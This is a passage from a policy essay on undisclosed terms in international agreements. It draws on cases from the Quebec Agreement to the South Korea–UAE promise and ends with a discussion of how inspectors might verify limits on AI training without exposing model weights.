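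Kim also said that South Korea could not send troops into a conflict without the Assembly's approval. Kim Jong-dae, an opposition lawmaker, concluded that the government had deceived both its own citizens and the UAE. He also claimed that there were six secret military deals in all and that the UAE had reacted angrily when Moon suspended one of the clauses, according to International Policy Digest's *Arabs Leverage Lucrative Nuclear Contracts to Enhance Security and Keep Options Open*.

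The former defence minister does not appear to have been punished. Prosecutors were already investigating Lee, and The Diplomat's *Risky Business* (2018) describes how their inquiry drew attention to the Akh unit. Courts later jailed Lee for bribery and embezzlement unrelated to the promise. Relations with the UAE recovered quickly. Moon visited in March 2018, and the two countries upgraded their relationship to a "special strategic partnership".

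It is harder to say whether the promise survived, because neither government has published the text. The BESA Center (2018) noted that it was not even clear whether a "crisis" meant only a foreign attack or also unrest inside the UAE.

The UAE came under foreign attack in 2026, during the war with Iran. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Reaffirms Firm Commitment to Protecting Its Sovereignty* (2026) counted nearly 3,000 Iranian missiles and drones launched at the country. South Korea reportedly flew in about 30 interceptor missiles from its own reserves while the United States was moving air defences out of Korea. The EurAsian Times' *UAE-South Korea "Defense Pact" Rumors Resurface as Seoul Rushes Interceptor Missiles* (2026) noted that the Akh unit was still in the UAE. But President Lee Jae Myung ruled out sending forces to fight in the war, according to Bahk's *Wider Cheonghae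 mission may suck Korea into US war on Iran* (2026). Arms supplies and the training mission have therefore continued, but South Korea has not publicly acted on any duty to intervene.

### Punishment for the content and for the concealment

One way to separate the two complaints is to imagine that officials had published the term on the day they agreed to it. Any objections people would still have made are about the content, and the rest are about the concealment.

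Much of the anger in October 2000 was about learning of the aide-memoire from a newspaper. If Gore had published it in 1995, senators would still have argued about the submarine, but with the whole text available and no election a few weeks away. The administration had a good answer to their objections.

Publishing Japan's port-call understanding in 1960 could have been disastrous for the government, because the public would have objected to the weapons themselves. By 2010 the weapons had been off the ships for almost twenty years, and the panel mainly criticized the lies.

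The South Korean promise is different because officials hid it to avoid a vote. If they had published it, the Assembly could have rejected it, and the UAE might have given the reactor contract to someone else. Kim's concealment was therefore part of what was wrong with the bargain, because it denied the Assembly a decision that the constitution gave it.

Objections to a term's content often fade as weapons become obsolete and wars end, but every new denial makes the concealment worse. Later officials inherit a longer history of false answers, which makes the record hard to correct even when they want to. Kitaoka and his colleagues found that Ohira, after his talk with Reischauer in 1963, kept looking for a way to make the government's statements to the Diet match the facts. Officials tried again in 1974, but neither attempt succeeded.

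Punishment also tends to come too late. Officials who hide a term benefit immediately, but by the time it comes out they have often retired or died, and the embarrassment falls on people who had no part in the decision. Kitaoka and his colleagues recommend that governments reconsider old secrecy decisions when a long time has passed, circumstances have changed or a new party has taken office. A fixed review date would help more, because a minister could then correct the record routinely instead of having to volunteer an admission.

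### How long a secret lasts

Suppose a hidden term has a 5 per cent chance of coming out each year, however long it has already stayed secret. Its chance of staying secret for *n* years is then 0.95ⁿ. That chance falls to one half after about 13.5 years, 28 per cent after 25 years and about 8 per cent after 50 years.

A small annual risk of disclosure therefore adds up to a large one over a long agreement, but it may not worry the person who takes it. A minister who expects to leave office in four years has an 81 per cent chance of leaving before the secret comes out.

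The risk of disclosure also grows with the number of people who know. If nine people share a secret and each independently has about a 0.57 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, the secret has a 5 per cent chance of coming out that year. With eighteen people, the yearly chance is almost 10 per cent, and the secret has an even chance of coming out within seven years.

The figure of 5 per cent is only an illustration, and nobody can work out the real one from exposed cases alone. The aide-memoire stayed secret for about five years before the leak, the South Korean promise for about eight, and the port-call understanding for 21 years before Reischauer's interview. An average of these numbers would leave out all the agreements that are still secret.

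Secrets that have come out can be a misleading guide to those that have not. Suppose two groups of secrets were all made 25 years ago, and the annual risk of exposure is 5 per cent in the first group and 1 per cent in the second. By now about 72 per cent of the first group would have come out, but only about 22 per cent of the second. Yet the exposed secrets would have lasted similar times on average, about 10 years in the first group and 12 in the second. A historian who saw only the exposed cases could hardly tell the groups apart, even though for every 100 exposed secrets, about 38 would still be hidden in the first group and about 350 in the second.

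If the United States makes a dozen binding secret agreements a year, as Deeks estimates, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposure every year, then after four decades about ten would come out annually. That seems many more than newspapers report, so the risk for a routine agreement may be well below 5 per cent. But Deeks's figure is uncertain, and some dull agreements may come out unnoticed.

The risk also probably varies from year to year. The aide-memoire leaked just before an election, and the Japanese and South Korean governments acknowledged their secrets only after another party took power. A term can be fairly safe while one party governs and then become very exposed within months, so even a correct average would be a poor guide for any particular secret.

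## Whether an undisclosed promise can be relied on

Kennedy's promise to remove the Jupiter missiles was easy to keep because the missiles were obsolete and were gone within about six months, while he was still president. Most promises about dangerous technologies have to last for years, under leaders who did not make them and may not know about them. Scholars disagree about whether a government should trust a secret promise of that kind.

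### Why a secret promise may be weak

A leader who breaks a public promise loses support at home because voters can see what happened. Political scientists call this loss an audience cost. Voters don't know about a secret promise, so a leader who breaks one may lose only the partner's goodwill.

Lipson (1991) argues in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the country's reputation on it. Governments still choose less formal agreements when they want to avoid a visible pledge or a fight over ratification, to act quickly and quietly, or to stay free to change the deal or renounce it. A partner should worry about the last motive, because a government that wants the freedom to renounce a deal must think it might use it.

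Informal promises can be weak even when they are public. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the United States "would not undercut" SALT II, an arms treaty that the Senate had never approved, if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The Reagan administration argued about this policy for another year before the president publicly endorsed it, and Lipson notes that even then it need not have bound Congress or the courts. But Congress at least knew about the promise, whereas a legislature or a new president can unknowingly break a secret one.

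Unwritten promises are also vague. The United States and Israel have cooperated on intelligence under informal accords since a secret agreement of 1951, and they had an understanding that neither would run covert operations against the other. Both still spied on each other a little. When Jonathan Pollard, an American naval analyst, turned out to be a paid Israeli agent, American officials thought Israel had gone far beyond the usual cheating. Lipson uses the case to show how hard it is to tell what violates an agreement whose limits aren't written down.

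### Why it may hold anyway

In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues, by contrast, that a leader can reassure an adversary in secret because the secret puts the leader at risk. If a leader privately offers a concession that voters or allies would hate, the adversary can harm the leader by revealing it. The worse the scandal would be, the more seriously the adversary can take the offer.

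Suppose a leader would gain *b* by breaking a secret promise and lose *c* if the promise became public. The chance of exposure is *q* if the leader breaks it and *r* if the leader keeps it, since secrets sometimes leak anyway. Keeping the promise is the better choice if (*q* − *r*)*c* is greater than *b*. With *b* = 4, *c* = 10, *q* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, the left side is 5, so the leader keeps it. But a successor can blame the embarrassment on the previous government, and so might lose only 3 from exposure. The left side then falls to 1.5, and breaking the promise becomes the better choice.

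The partner must also be able to prove that the promise existed and be willing to reveal it. Robert Kennedy made the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles harder to prove by handing back Khrushchev's letter about it. A partner's willingness is harder for outsiders to judge, because revealing the promise will often embarrass a partner who also kept it secret.

Shuhei Kurizaki's argument differs from Yarhi-Milo's, though writers sometimes group the two together. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) models threats in a crisis where both leaders have a domestic audience. In the model, a private threat is less credible than a public one but can work equally well, because the leader who receives it can give way without political damage at home. Kurizaki's example is the dispute over Alaska's boundary with Canada at the start of the twentieth century. The model explains well why secrecy helps governments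 reach a settlement, but it gives the parties no reason to expect the settlement to last.

### The Quebec Agreement and the Hyde Park memorandum

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did, but could not spare the steel or the skilled workers in wartime. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their countries' efforts in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. They promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else, or give a third party information about it, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members would supervise the work.

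The agreement promised less sharing than its reputation suggests. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, it provided for "full and effective interchange" in scientific research but left the design and running of large plants to case-by-case arrangements. The agreement's only object was to finish the bomb as soon as possible during the war. Churchill also gave up any claim to post-war industrial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

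The promise about peacetime came a year later, in September 1944, when Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They agreed that collaboration on "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, should continue for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

Roosevelt died the following April. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, writes that Roosevelt had never disclosed the memorandum to any member of his government. That may be slightly too strong, because a note on the British copy records that Roosevelt's chief of staff, Admiral Leahy, was given another copy to pass to Churchill's scientific adviser. Still, the responsible American officials had no authenticated text, so Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask for one from the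 British, who wanted the promise kept. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the text that a special section of the Air Ministry had taken and a trusted officer had flown out.

The Quebec Agreement survived the change of president better. In July 1945, less than three months after Truman took office, the British consented to the bomb's use against Japan, as the agreement required. They did so in the Combined Policy Committee, on which Stimson sat. Both papers were secret, but the Quebec Agreement had a committee whose members knew its terms and met to carry them out.

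Few people in London knew of the Quebec Agreement. In April 1954 a former member of the War Cabinet told the House of Commons that those "entitled to know" had been aware of it, but he checked and withdrew the claim three days later (Hansard, 1954). Churchill told the House that the matter had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so the question of ratification "did not arise here or in the United States" (Hansard, 1954).

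### How Congress broke the promise

In November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a one-page statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Their officials then tried to write an agreement to replace the Quebec Agreement. The American members of their joint committee asked whether Article 102 of the UN Charter would oblige them to register it, and how publicity would affect UN talks on international control of atomic energy. In April 1946 the British proposed recording the arrangement only in the committee's minutes. The Americans answered that this would still change the basis of cooperation and have to be reported.

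The two governments could leave the old secret promise alone, but the duty to publish meant they could not easily renew it without disclosing it. The Americans had another reason to hesitate. Britain had just announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans did not want to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack.

When the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, complained, Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him the phrase included help with building plants, and that he had not signed on that understanding. His reading matches the Quebec Agreement's division between research and plants, but it is hard to reconcile with the Hyde Park memorandum, which promised full collaboration for military and commercial purposes.

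Congress, unaware of the argument, then settled it by passing the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed that August. The act made it a crime, punishable by up to death, to pass on "restricted data", which covered both civilian and military information. One of the act's stated purposes was a programme consistent with "international arrangements made by the United States". But it defined these as treaties approved by the Senate or agreements approved by Congress, and the wartime papers were neither. Brown writes that, from the American point of view, the act supplanted all the wartime agreements.

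Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, apparently thought Congress would have passed a different law if it had known about the Quebec Agreement. According to Hansard, Churchill showed him the agreement at the British embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952. Churchill later told the Commons that McMahon had said there would have been no McMahon Act if he had seen the agreement in time. McMahon had died by then and could not confirm this, and Churchill had good reason to remember the conversation that way.

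Other evidence, however, suggests that senators might have repudiated the Quebec Agreement if they had read it. McMahon's original bill had provided for some exchange of scientific information with other countries, but in February 1946 the public learned that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada. A British physicist from the wartime project's Montreal laboratory later went to prison. The bill's section on the "dissemination" of information became a section on its "control".

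Congress's reaction supports this view. Members learned of the agreement in 1947 and disliked the clause giving Britain a say over the American bomb. In January 1948 the administration replaced the agreement with a new understanding, called a modus vivendi, which dropped that clause. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the embarrassing political provisions were gone, along with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements of no definable status" of the war years. The next year, when the administration wanted wider cooperation, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive". Senator Eugene Millikin thought the United States had all the advantages and should use them, according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee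 on Atomic Energy* (1949).

Congress found it easy to break the Hyde Park promise because it did not know about it, but it might have done so even if it had known. Truman's officials had the text and were already refusing to share plant designs months before the 1946 Atomic Energy Act became law. Secrecy clearly did deprive Britain of the chance to argue its case before Congress voted, since Attlee could hardly lobby senators about a document they were not supposed to know existed.

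Uranium gave Britain some leverage. Under an interim deal of July 1946, Britain received half of the newly available ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme was running short. The modus vivendi gave the United States all of the Belgian Congo's production for two years and most of a British stockpile of about 3,200 tons. In return, Britain got technical exchange in nine areas, but even in these areas the Americans shared less than the British wanted because the 1946 act still applied.

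The 1948 paper was secret too. Lovett hoped to avoid giving each member of the committee a copy, and in April 1954 Churchill told the Commons, according to Hansard, that he would still need American and Canadian permission to publish it. But this time the committee heard the terms before anyone relied on them. Britain and the United States had no durable arrangement until 1958, after Congress amended the act to allow one.

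### The understanding between Nixon and Meir

Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, met President Nixon alone at the White House on 26 September 1969. Neither government has published a record of the conversation. The historian Avner Cohen concluded in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and later work that Israel would neither test a nuclear weapon nor announce that it had one, and that in return the United States would tolerate the programme and stop pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required it to give up nuclear weapons. American visits to Israel's reactor at Dimona soon ended. Kissinger had told Nixon in a July 1969 memorandum, since declassified, that the minimum American aim might be to keep Israeli possession "from becoming an established international fact".

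Nixon's understanding with Israel seems to support Yarhi-Milo's argument well. Nixon was about to bring the Non-Proliferation Treaty into force, and news that he had exempted an ally would have damaged American diplomacy in the Arab world and beyond. The understanding also lasted for decades, through presidents with very different views on the spread of nuclear weapons.

The understanding between Israel and the United States probably lasted because both governments kept getting what they wanted. Israel kept its weapons and avoided a confrontation, and the United States avoided an open Israeli arsenal that Arab states might have felt forced to match. Fear of exposure explains the understanding's survival less well. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper, and by the end of the 1990s a book had described the understanding.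 If embarrassment had held the bargain together, it should have weakened as the secret came out. Israel would also have gained little by exposing an American breach, because it wanted silence as much as Washington did.

The promise was also unusual because keeping it mostly meant saying nothing. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel 2022) shows in a formal model that states can credibly reassure each other just by maintaining a cooperative outward narrative. Israel's public line that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East worked a little like this. As long as Israel kept to that line, it could not test openly or make nuclear threats, and Washington could check those two restrictions through news reports.

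The United States could not fully check whether Israel was keeping to the understanding. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a double flash over the South Atlantic that resembled a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that it probably was not one, but other American scientists and intelligence officials disagreed, and some suspected an Israeli test. If they were right, Israel had broken the central term of the understanding and the United States had chosen not to find out. A government that has hidden a bargain has a reason to overlook a breach of it, which is nearly the opposite of what the exposure argument implies.

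Israel did not trust the spoken promise to bind later presidents. Adam Entous reported in The New Yorker in 2018 that Bill Clinton had signed a secret letter in 1998, during Israeli-Palestinian negotiations at Wye River, assuring Israel that no American arms control initiative would "detract" from its "deterrent" capabilities. George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump reportedly signed similar letters. When Trump's aides arrived in 2017, they found no copies of the earlier letters, which had gone to the archives, but the Israelis had kept theirs. Like Stimson in 1945, the new officials relied on the other side's record of what their country had promised.

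The letters probably offer the best practical lesson from this case, which is that a recipient can ask each new leader to renew a promise. This reduces the risk that a successor will not know of the promise, and it warns the recipient early if the new leader refuses to renew it. But it would not have protected the Hyde Park promise from a Congress that knew nothing about it.

### What the studies of secret alliances measured

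A few cases cannot show how reliable secret promises usually are. Military alliances are the only kind of secret agreement for which scholars have large datasets. Kuo's *Following the Leader* uses one of these, the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which covers 1815 to 2003. ATOP includes only written agreements in which states promise to fight for each other, stay neutral, refrain from fighting each other or consult in a crisis. Its coders record whether the parties hid a whole treaty or some of its articles. The promises about the Jupiters and Israel's weapons would not qualify, because leaders made them orally.

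Kuo finds that nearly all alliances were secret from 1873 to 1894, which he calls the Bismarckian era. Secrecy fell steeply after the First World War, and since then only a negligible share of alliances, and sometimes none, have been secret.

The second finding may overstate the decline in secret alliances. Kuo counts pairs of allies, so an alliance of twelve states, such as NATO at its founding, counts 66 times and a pact between two states counts once. If NATO had existed alongside ten secret two-state pacts, ten of the eleven alliances would have been secret but only 13 per cent of the pairs. Recent secret pacts may also be missing because nobody has exposed them yet. But counting pairs cannot explain the fall between the world wars, when alliances were still small, so much of the decline is probably real.

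The figures offer only limited evidence about reliability. Alliances failed often in the Bismarckian era, whereas only 3.89 per cent collapsed outside that period and others like it. Alliances also failed often between the wars, when few were secret. Both periods had loose, short-term pacts with few joint institutions, which seems a better explanation for the failures than secrecy. The Combined Policy Committee fits this explanation, since the wartime promise with a joint body behind it held up better after Roosevelt's death than the one without.

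Other studies examine how secret alliances affect outsiders. In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub treat them as a source of strength that rivals cannot see. Suppose a hidden ally gives a state a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, but its rival, unaware of the ally, puts its own chance at 60 per cent. If each side would lose the equivalent of 5 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, each will insist on at least 55 per cent in a settlement, and no settlement can give both that much. If the rival knew of the ally, it would accept 35 per cent, making a deal possible. Bas and Schub concluded that this kind of optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*.

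*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) examines why states form secret alliances even though an alliance can't deter adversaries who don't know about it. It argues that a public alliance also reveals whose side a state is on, and may alarm a country that had thought that state friendly. In the paper's model, allies prefer secrecy when there is enough uncertainty about who is aligned with whom. The paper attributes the decline of secrecy to the Cold War, which made the sides obvious, and to nuclear weapons, which made public alliances better deterrents. Kuo's data suggest that the decline began a generation earlier, so this explanation is at best incomplete. The new rules on registering treaties and the disgrace of the wartime pacts may also have contributed.

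Bils and Smith also find that secret alliances weaken the deterrent value of public ones that exist at the same time. Similarly, if governments come to expect hidden exemptions from limits on a technology, they could have less reason to believe a published ceiling, even one with no exemptions.

Extending the numbers any further would be unwise, because allies usually share an enemy, whereas the parties to an arms control agreement are often each other's enemies. A promise to fight must also be kept on a particular day, when the partner can see whether the troops arrive. Promises to share reactor designs or limit a laboratory's work must be kept continuously, and a government can gradually fall short of them, as the United States did in 1946 while its officials were still discussing what "full and effective cooperation" meant.

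## Hidden obligations and confidential inspection data

When a government promises to limit its plutonium or its AI training, its partners will want to check that it is keeping the promise. Inspectors usually see more than they need. They may learn how a company makes its product at a fuel plant, or where the guards stand at a military base. Governments therefore admit inspectors only if they keep much of what they see confidential.

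### Telling a term from data

In the plutonium agreement, the ceiling of five kilograms is a term, while a measurement of 4.2 kilograms in a laboratory's store is data. Secret terms and secret data are usually hidden from different people. Both governments have a copy of a secret annex, so it is hidden only from outsiders. Inspection data are often hidden from one of the parties, because a state may let inspectors weigh its plutonium on condition that they do not give its rival a plan of the building. A government can therefore justify withholding the plan by saying that its rival would learn its secrets. It cannot justify hiding an exemption this way, because the rival has signed it. It would have to name somebody else who might misuse the knowledge, such as a terrorist group.

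Terms are easy to confuse with data because officials mark both "confidential" and often put them in the same document. An inspection plan for a nuclear plant may list the rooms inspectors can enter, which is a term, and include a drawing of the plant, which is data. Governments also have a reason to blur the difference, since keeping data secret is more respectable than keeping terms secret.

One way to tell hidden obligations from confidential inspection data is to imagine that everyone knew exactly what the state had done. A confidential paper contains a hidden term if people who had read it would still disagree with people who had read only the public text about whether the state broke the agreement. A note that plutonium in scrap does not count towards the ceiling is a hidden term, as was the decision to leave uranium in sludge out of Iran's 300-kilogram limit, while the measurement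 of 4.2 kilograms is inspection data.

### Confidential procedures and the strictness of a public rule

Inspection procedures are harder to classify. Suppose the five-kilogram ceiling is public and covers every laboratory, but a confidential paper allows inspectors only one visit a year. A state with six kilograms still breaks the agreement, so the paper has not changed the ceiling. But the state is less likely to be caught than with monthly visits, and a neighbour that relies on the ceiling is less safe than it thinks.

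The IAEA has many confidential documents on how it inspects states. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains how they work. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that have no nuclear weapons must make an inspection agreement with the agency. The practical details go into "subsidiary arrangements", which include an attachment for each plant that sets how often routine inspections take place and which "strategic points" the inspectors may enter. The agency and the state settle these arrangements by exchanging letters, and the agency keeps the arrangements confidential. The agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states, must approve the main agreement but not the arrangements.

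The arrangements are undisclosed terms because they contain promises of access that the public cannot read, but they are a fairly mild case. The main agreement requires them, so their existence is public. The IAEA publishes a blank model that shows which subjects a completed arrangement covers. The standard agreement also sets public limits on routine inspections, including a maximum of one a year at a site with five kilograms of plutonium or less. If the agency thinks it has too little information, it can seek a special inspection, which is not restricted to the strategic points.

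States had to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the design of a new plant "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrived there, but unpublished arrangements with each country set the actual deadline. In February 1992, the agency's Board decided that the phrase meant as soon as a government decides to build the plant or authorises its construction, and it had the arrangements changed to match. That standard is public, so outsiders can learn it without seeing any country's arrangement. They had no comparable standard for judging the 2015 arrangement on sampling at Parchin, which the agency and Iran wrote for that one site.

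The IAEA's duty to protect inspection data is public. The agency has published its main inspection agreement with Iran, which contains the usual clause requiring "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Under the standard agreement, the agency may pass specific information only to its Board and to staff who need it. It may publish summaries of a country's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the country agrees. A country with a particularly sensitive design can ask inspectors to study it on the country's premises instead of sending the agency a copy.

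Each year, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) releases mainly its conclusions, for example that all the nuclear material a country declared has stayed in peaceful use. But if the IAEA's Board of Governors finds a state in violation, confidentiality does not prevent the Board from reporting the state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iraq, North Korea and Iran.

### The chemical weapons rules

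The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. An inspector who revealed a valuable process could harm the company that owned it, so the negotiators put confidentiality rules in a public annex to the treaty.

Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record anything they happen to see that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans can stay locked up at the plant. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The organisation must give a country at least 30 days' notice before it clears an employee to read confidential files about that country.

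A longer policy, in the version adopted by the OPCW (2017), divides confidential information into three levels according to the harm that a leak could do:

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to the treaty, a state, a company or a citizen | General reports on inspection results, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, agreements on how to inspect a particular plant |
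| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Chemical samples, site plans, lists of a company's customers |

The policy also requires the director-general to investigate any leak that a member state alleges. If a first review finds a case to answer, the director-general can suspend the suspected employee or cut off their access to files. The director-general then writes a full report for those directly involved and a version without the confidential details, which any member state can request. Employees who broke the rules face disciplinary measures, and in serious cases the director-general can lift their immunity from prosecution. A state dissatisfied with the investigation can take the matter to a special commission. The organisation itself is not liable for leaks by its staff, even when a company loses a trade secret.

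Under the OPCW policy, a state may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation. Nor can a state stop the organisation from giving other members the information the treaty entitles them to, such as that state's annual declarations. These rules come close to the public rule on secrecy that Dennis Thompson wanted, because citizens can read who may withhold what from whom.

The policy is weaker on how long secrecy lasts. The country that supplies information chooses its classification, which lasts indefinitely unless the country sets an end date. The organisation needs that country's written consent to declassify the information. Historians may therefore never see the files that would show how well the inspections worked. Agreements on inspecting particular plants can also be classified, so outsiders cannot always tell how strict an inspection is.

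### When inspection reveals too much

Confidentiality rules matter for national security as well as for companies. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal enough to endanger the inspected state. If so, that state will refuse the inspections, and its rival will refuse a deal without them.

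A simplified version of their model shows how this happens:

1. The inspected state would gain 10 by secretly building banned weapons, but lose 30 if its rival caught it. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating does not pay when 10(1 − *p*) is no more than 30*p*. So *p* must be at least 25 per cent.
2. The rival's satellites and spies provide only a 10 per cent chance, so it needs inspectors.
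3. The inspectors also learn about the state's military weaknesses. Keeping the deal is worth 20 to the rival. Attacking would be worth 12 without inspectors, but each 10 percentage points that inspection adds to *p* makes an attack worth 2 more. At 50 per cent, attacking is worth as much as keeping the deal.
4. Both states can therefore accept any inspections that put *p* between 25 and 50 per cent.

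Now suppose the state builds its weapons where it keeps other military secrets, so that each 10-point rise in *p* makes an attack worth 8 more. Attacking then becomes as good as keeping the deal when *p* is only 20 per cent. Inspections that are safe for one state are too weak for the other, so the two states cannot make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

The parties can solve this problem in several ways. If better satellites raise the unaided chance of detection to 25 per cent, the rival no longer needs inspectors. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, since similar talks had failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough. The parties can also choose a limit that makes cheating less rewarding. If the inspected state would gain only 3 by cheating, a 9 per cent chance of detection is enough. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons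 is easier to police than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter much less.

Another solution is to design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors be able to visit missile sites in either country "anytime, anywhere". It later realised it could not accept this itself, because Soviet inspectors would see sensitive American factories. Under the arrangement that led to the INF Treaty of 1987, inspectors would monitor one missile factory, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a publicly banned type. The sensor did not reveal the technical details of permitted missiles.

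In Iraq, nobody found such a solution. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. In recordings captured later, Saddam Hussein and his officials discussed whether inspections would endanger the regime. They had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had weapons.

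Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence because it assumes that a clean inspection report would have satisfied Washington, and they themselves describe an American campaign to overthrow Saddam. But they show convincingly that a government can resist inspection even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

Their three groups of cases include arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arises in important negotiations, but not how much of the spending it caused. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic politics also matters, because social unrest and changes of leadership can make rivals more willing to agree on arms control and can influence how intrusive the inspections are.

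In principle, a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying would remove the trade-off. The IAEA and the OPCW try to approximate this with their confidentiality rules. These rules work only if the inspected state believes that its rivals have no agents among the inspectors, so the OPCW's elaborate procedure for handling leaks is an important part of its inspection system.

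### What inspectors of AI training would have to see

Suppose governments agreed that nobody may train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computing, or release one before testing whether it would help people make biological weapons. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking such rules into four questions:

- Did the computing that a developer declared really produce the models and outputs it says it did?
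- Do those models have the properties that the rule requires?
- Do the declared jobs account for all the use of known data centres?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres or large hidden collections of AI chips?

They consider only large projects, which use thousands of AI chips for several months, so inspectors would leave smaller developers alone.

Answering the first two questions could expose a company's most valuable secrets. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The training code contains algorithms that could help a competitor build an equally good model with fewer chips. If the rule covers models already in use, the records may include users' private conversations. The locations and layouts of the data centres would also help someone planning sabotage or a missile strike.

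The trade-off is therefore likely to be severe. Copying a model's weights gives an inspector the model itself, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium without acquiring any. Permitted and forbidden computing also run on the same chips, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a banned activity closely resembles a civilian one.

### Checking a rule without exposing the model

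Several proposals would let a country check a rival's AI training without seeing the model. Scher and Thiergart survey many of them in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on catastrophic risks from AI.

One method, called compute accounting, resembles an audit. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 100 days, which gives it a million chip-days. The operator records every job. The inspectors choose some jobs, rerun parts of them in a separate data centre that both countries trust, and compare the results with the records. If they confirm jobs that used 850,000 chip-days, and a banned training run would need 400,000, the remaining 150,000 are too few for a violation at that site. The inspectors must also add up the unconfirmed chip-days from all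 the country's data centres, because one training run can be split across several sites.

The rival government would learn the totals and whether the results matched, but would never receive the weights or the code. The secret material would still have to enter the shared data centre, so both countries would have to be sure that nobody could copy it there. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". The shared data centre replaces the neutral inspectorate, and a government that suspected spies among the UN inspectors in Iraq would probably suspect the data centre too.

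Other methods need less access to secrets. Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal links but only slow links to the outside, so it could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run with other groups. As with the missile sensor, the inspectors would check the equipment without reading any code. Baker and colleagues also propose attaching devices to chips to record the data passing between them or measure their power use. Equipment that both sides had vetted would analyse the readings confidentially.

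To test a model's abilities, the parties could use a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. One country could then test another's model without seeing its weights, and the developer would not see the test questions.

Secret test questions raise the same difficulty as the IAEA's unpublished arrangements. Governments may have good reason to keep questions about biological weapons secret, since the questions could be dangerous. But an easy set of questions would let almost any model pass, so a rule that sounds strict could require very little. Governments could publish the pass mark and the subjects the test covers, and let independent scientists read the questions in confidence.

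### Which methods are ready

The simplest methods need no new technology. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing security cameras if governments let them in. Baker and colleagues consider staff interviews and whistleblower programmes nearly ready, and intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI projects. But it is unclear how well these methods would work, because they depend on what employees know and are willing to reveal.

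The methods that protect secrets best are less developed. Some AI chips already have secure enclaves, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a determined government. They thought engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods in their survey needed years of research. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested. They did not expect the chip-based methods to be reliable against a government determined to cheat until development and testing were much further along.

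Governments that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to rely mostly on physical access and people. Scher and Thiergart are right that greater access can often make up for missing technology, but it gives inspectors more chances to learn secrets. Each government would probably want to negotiate privately over which rooms inspectors could enter and which employees they could question. The parties could still publish a model inspection plan and a minimum standard of access, as the IAEA's members have done for nuclear plants, and keep only the details of each site confidential.

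## Undisclosed terms in government agreements on AI so far

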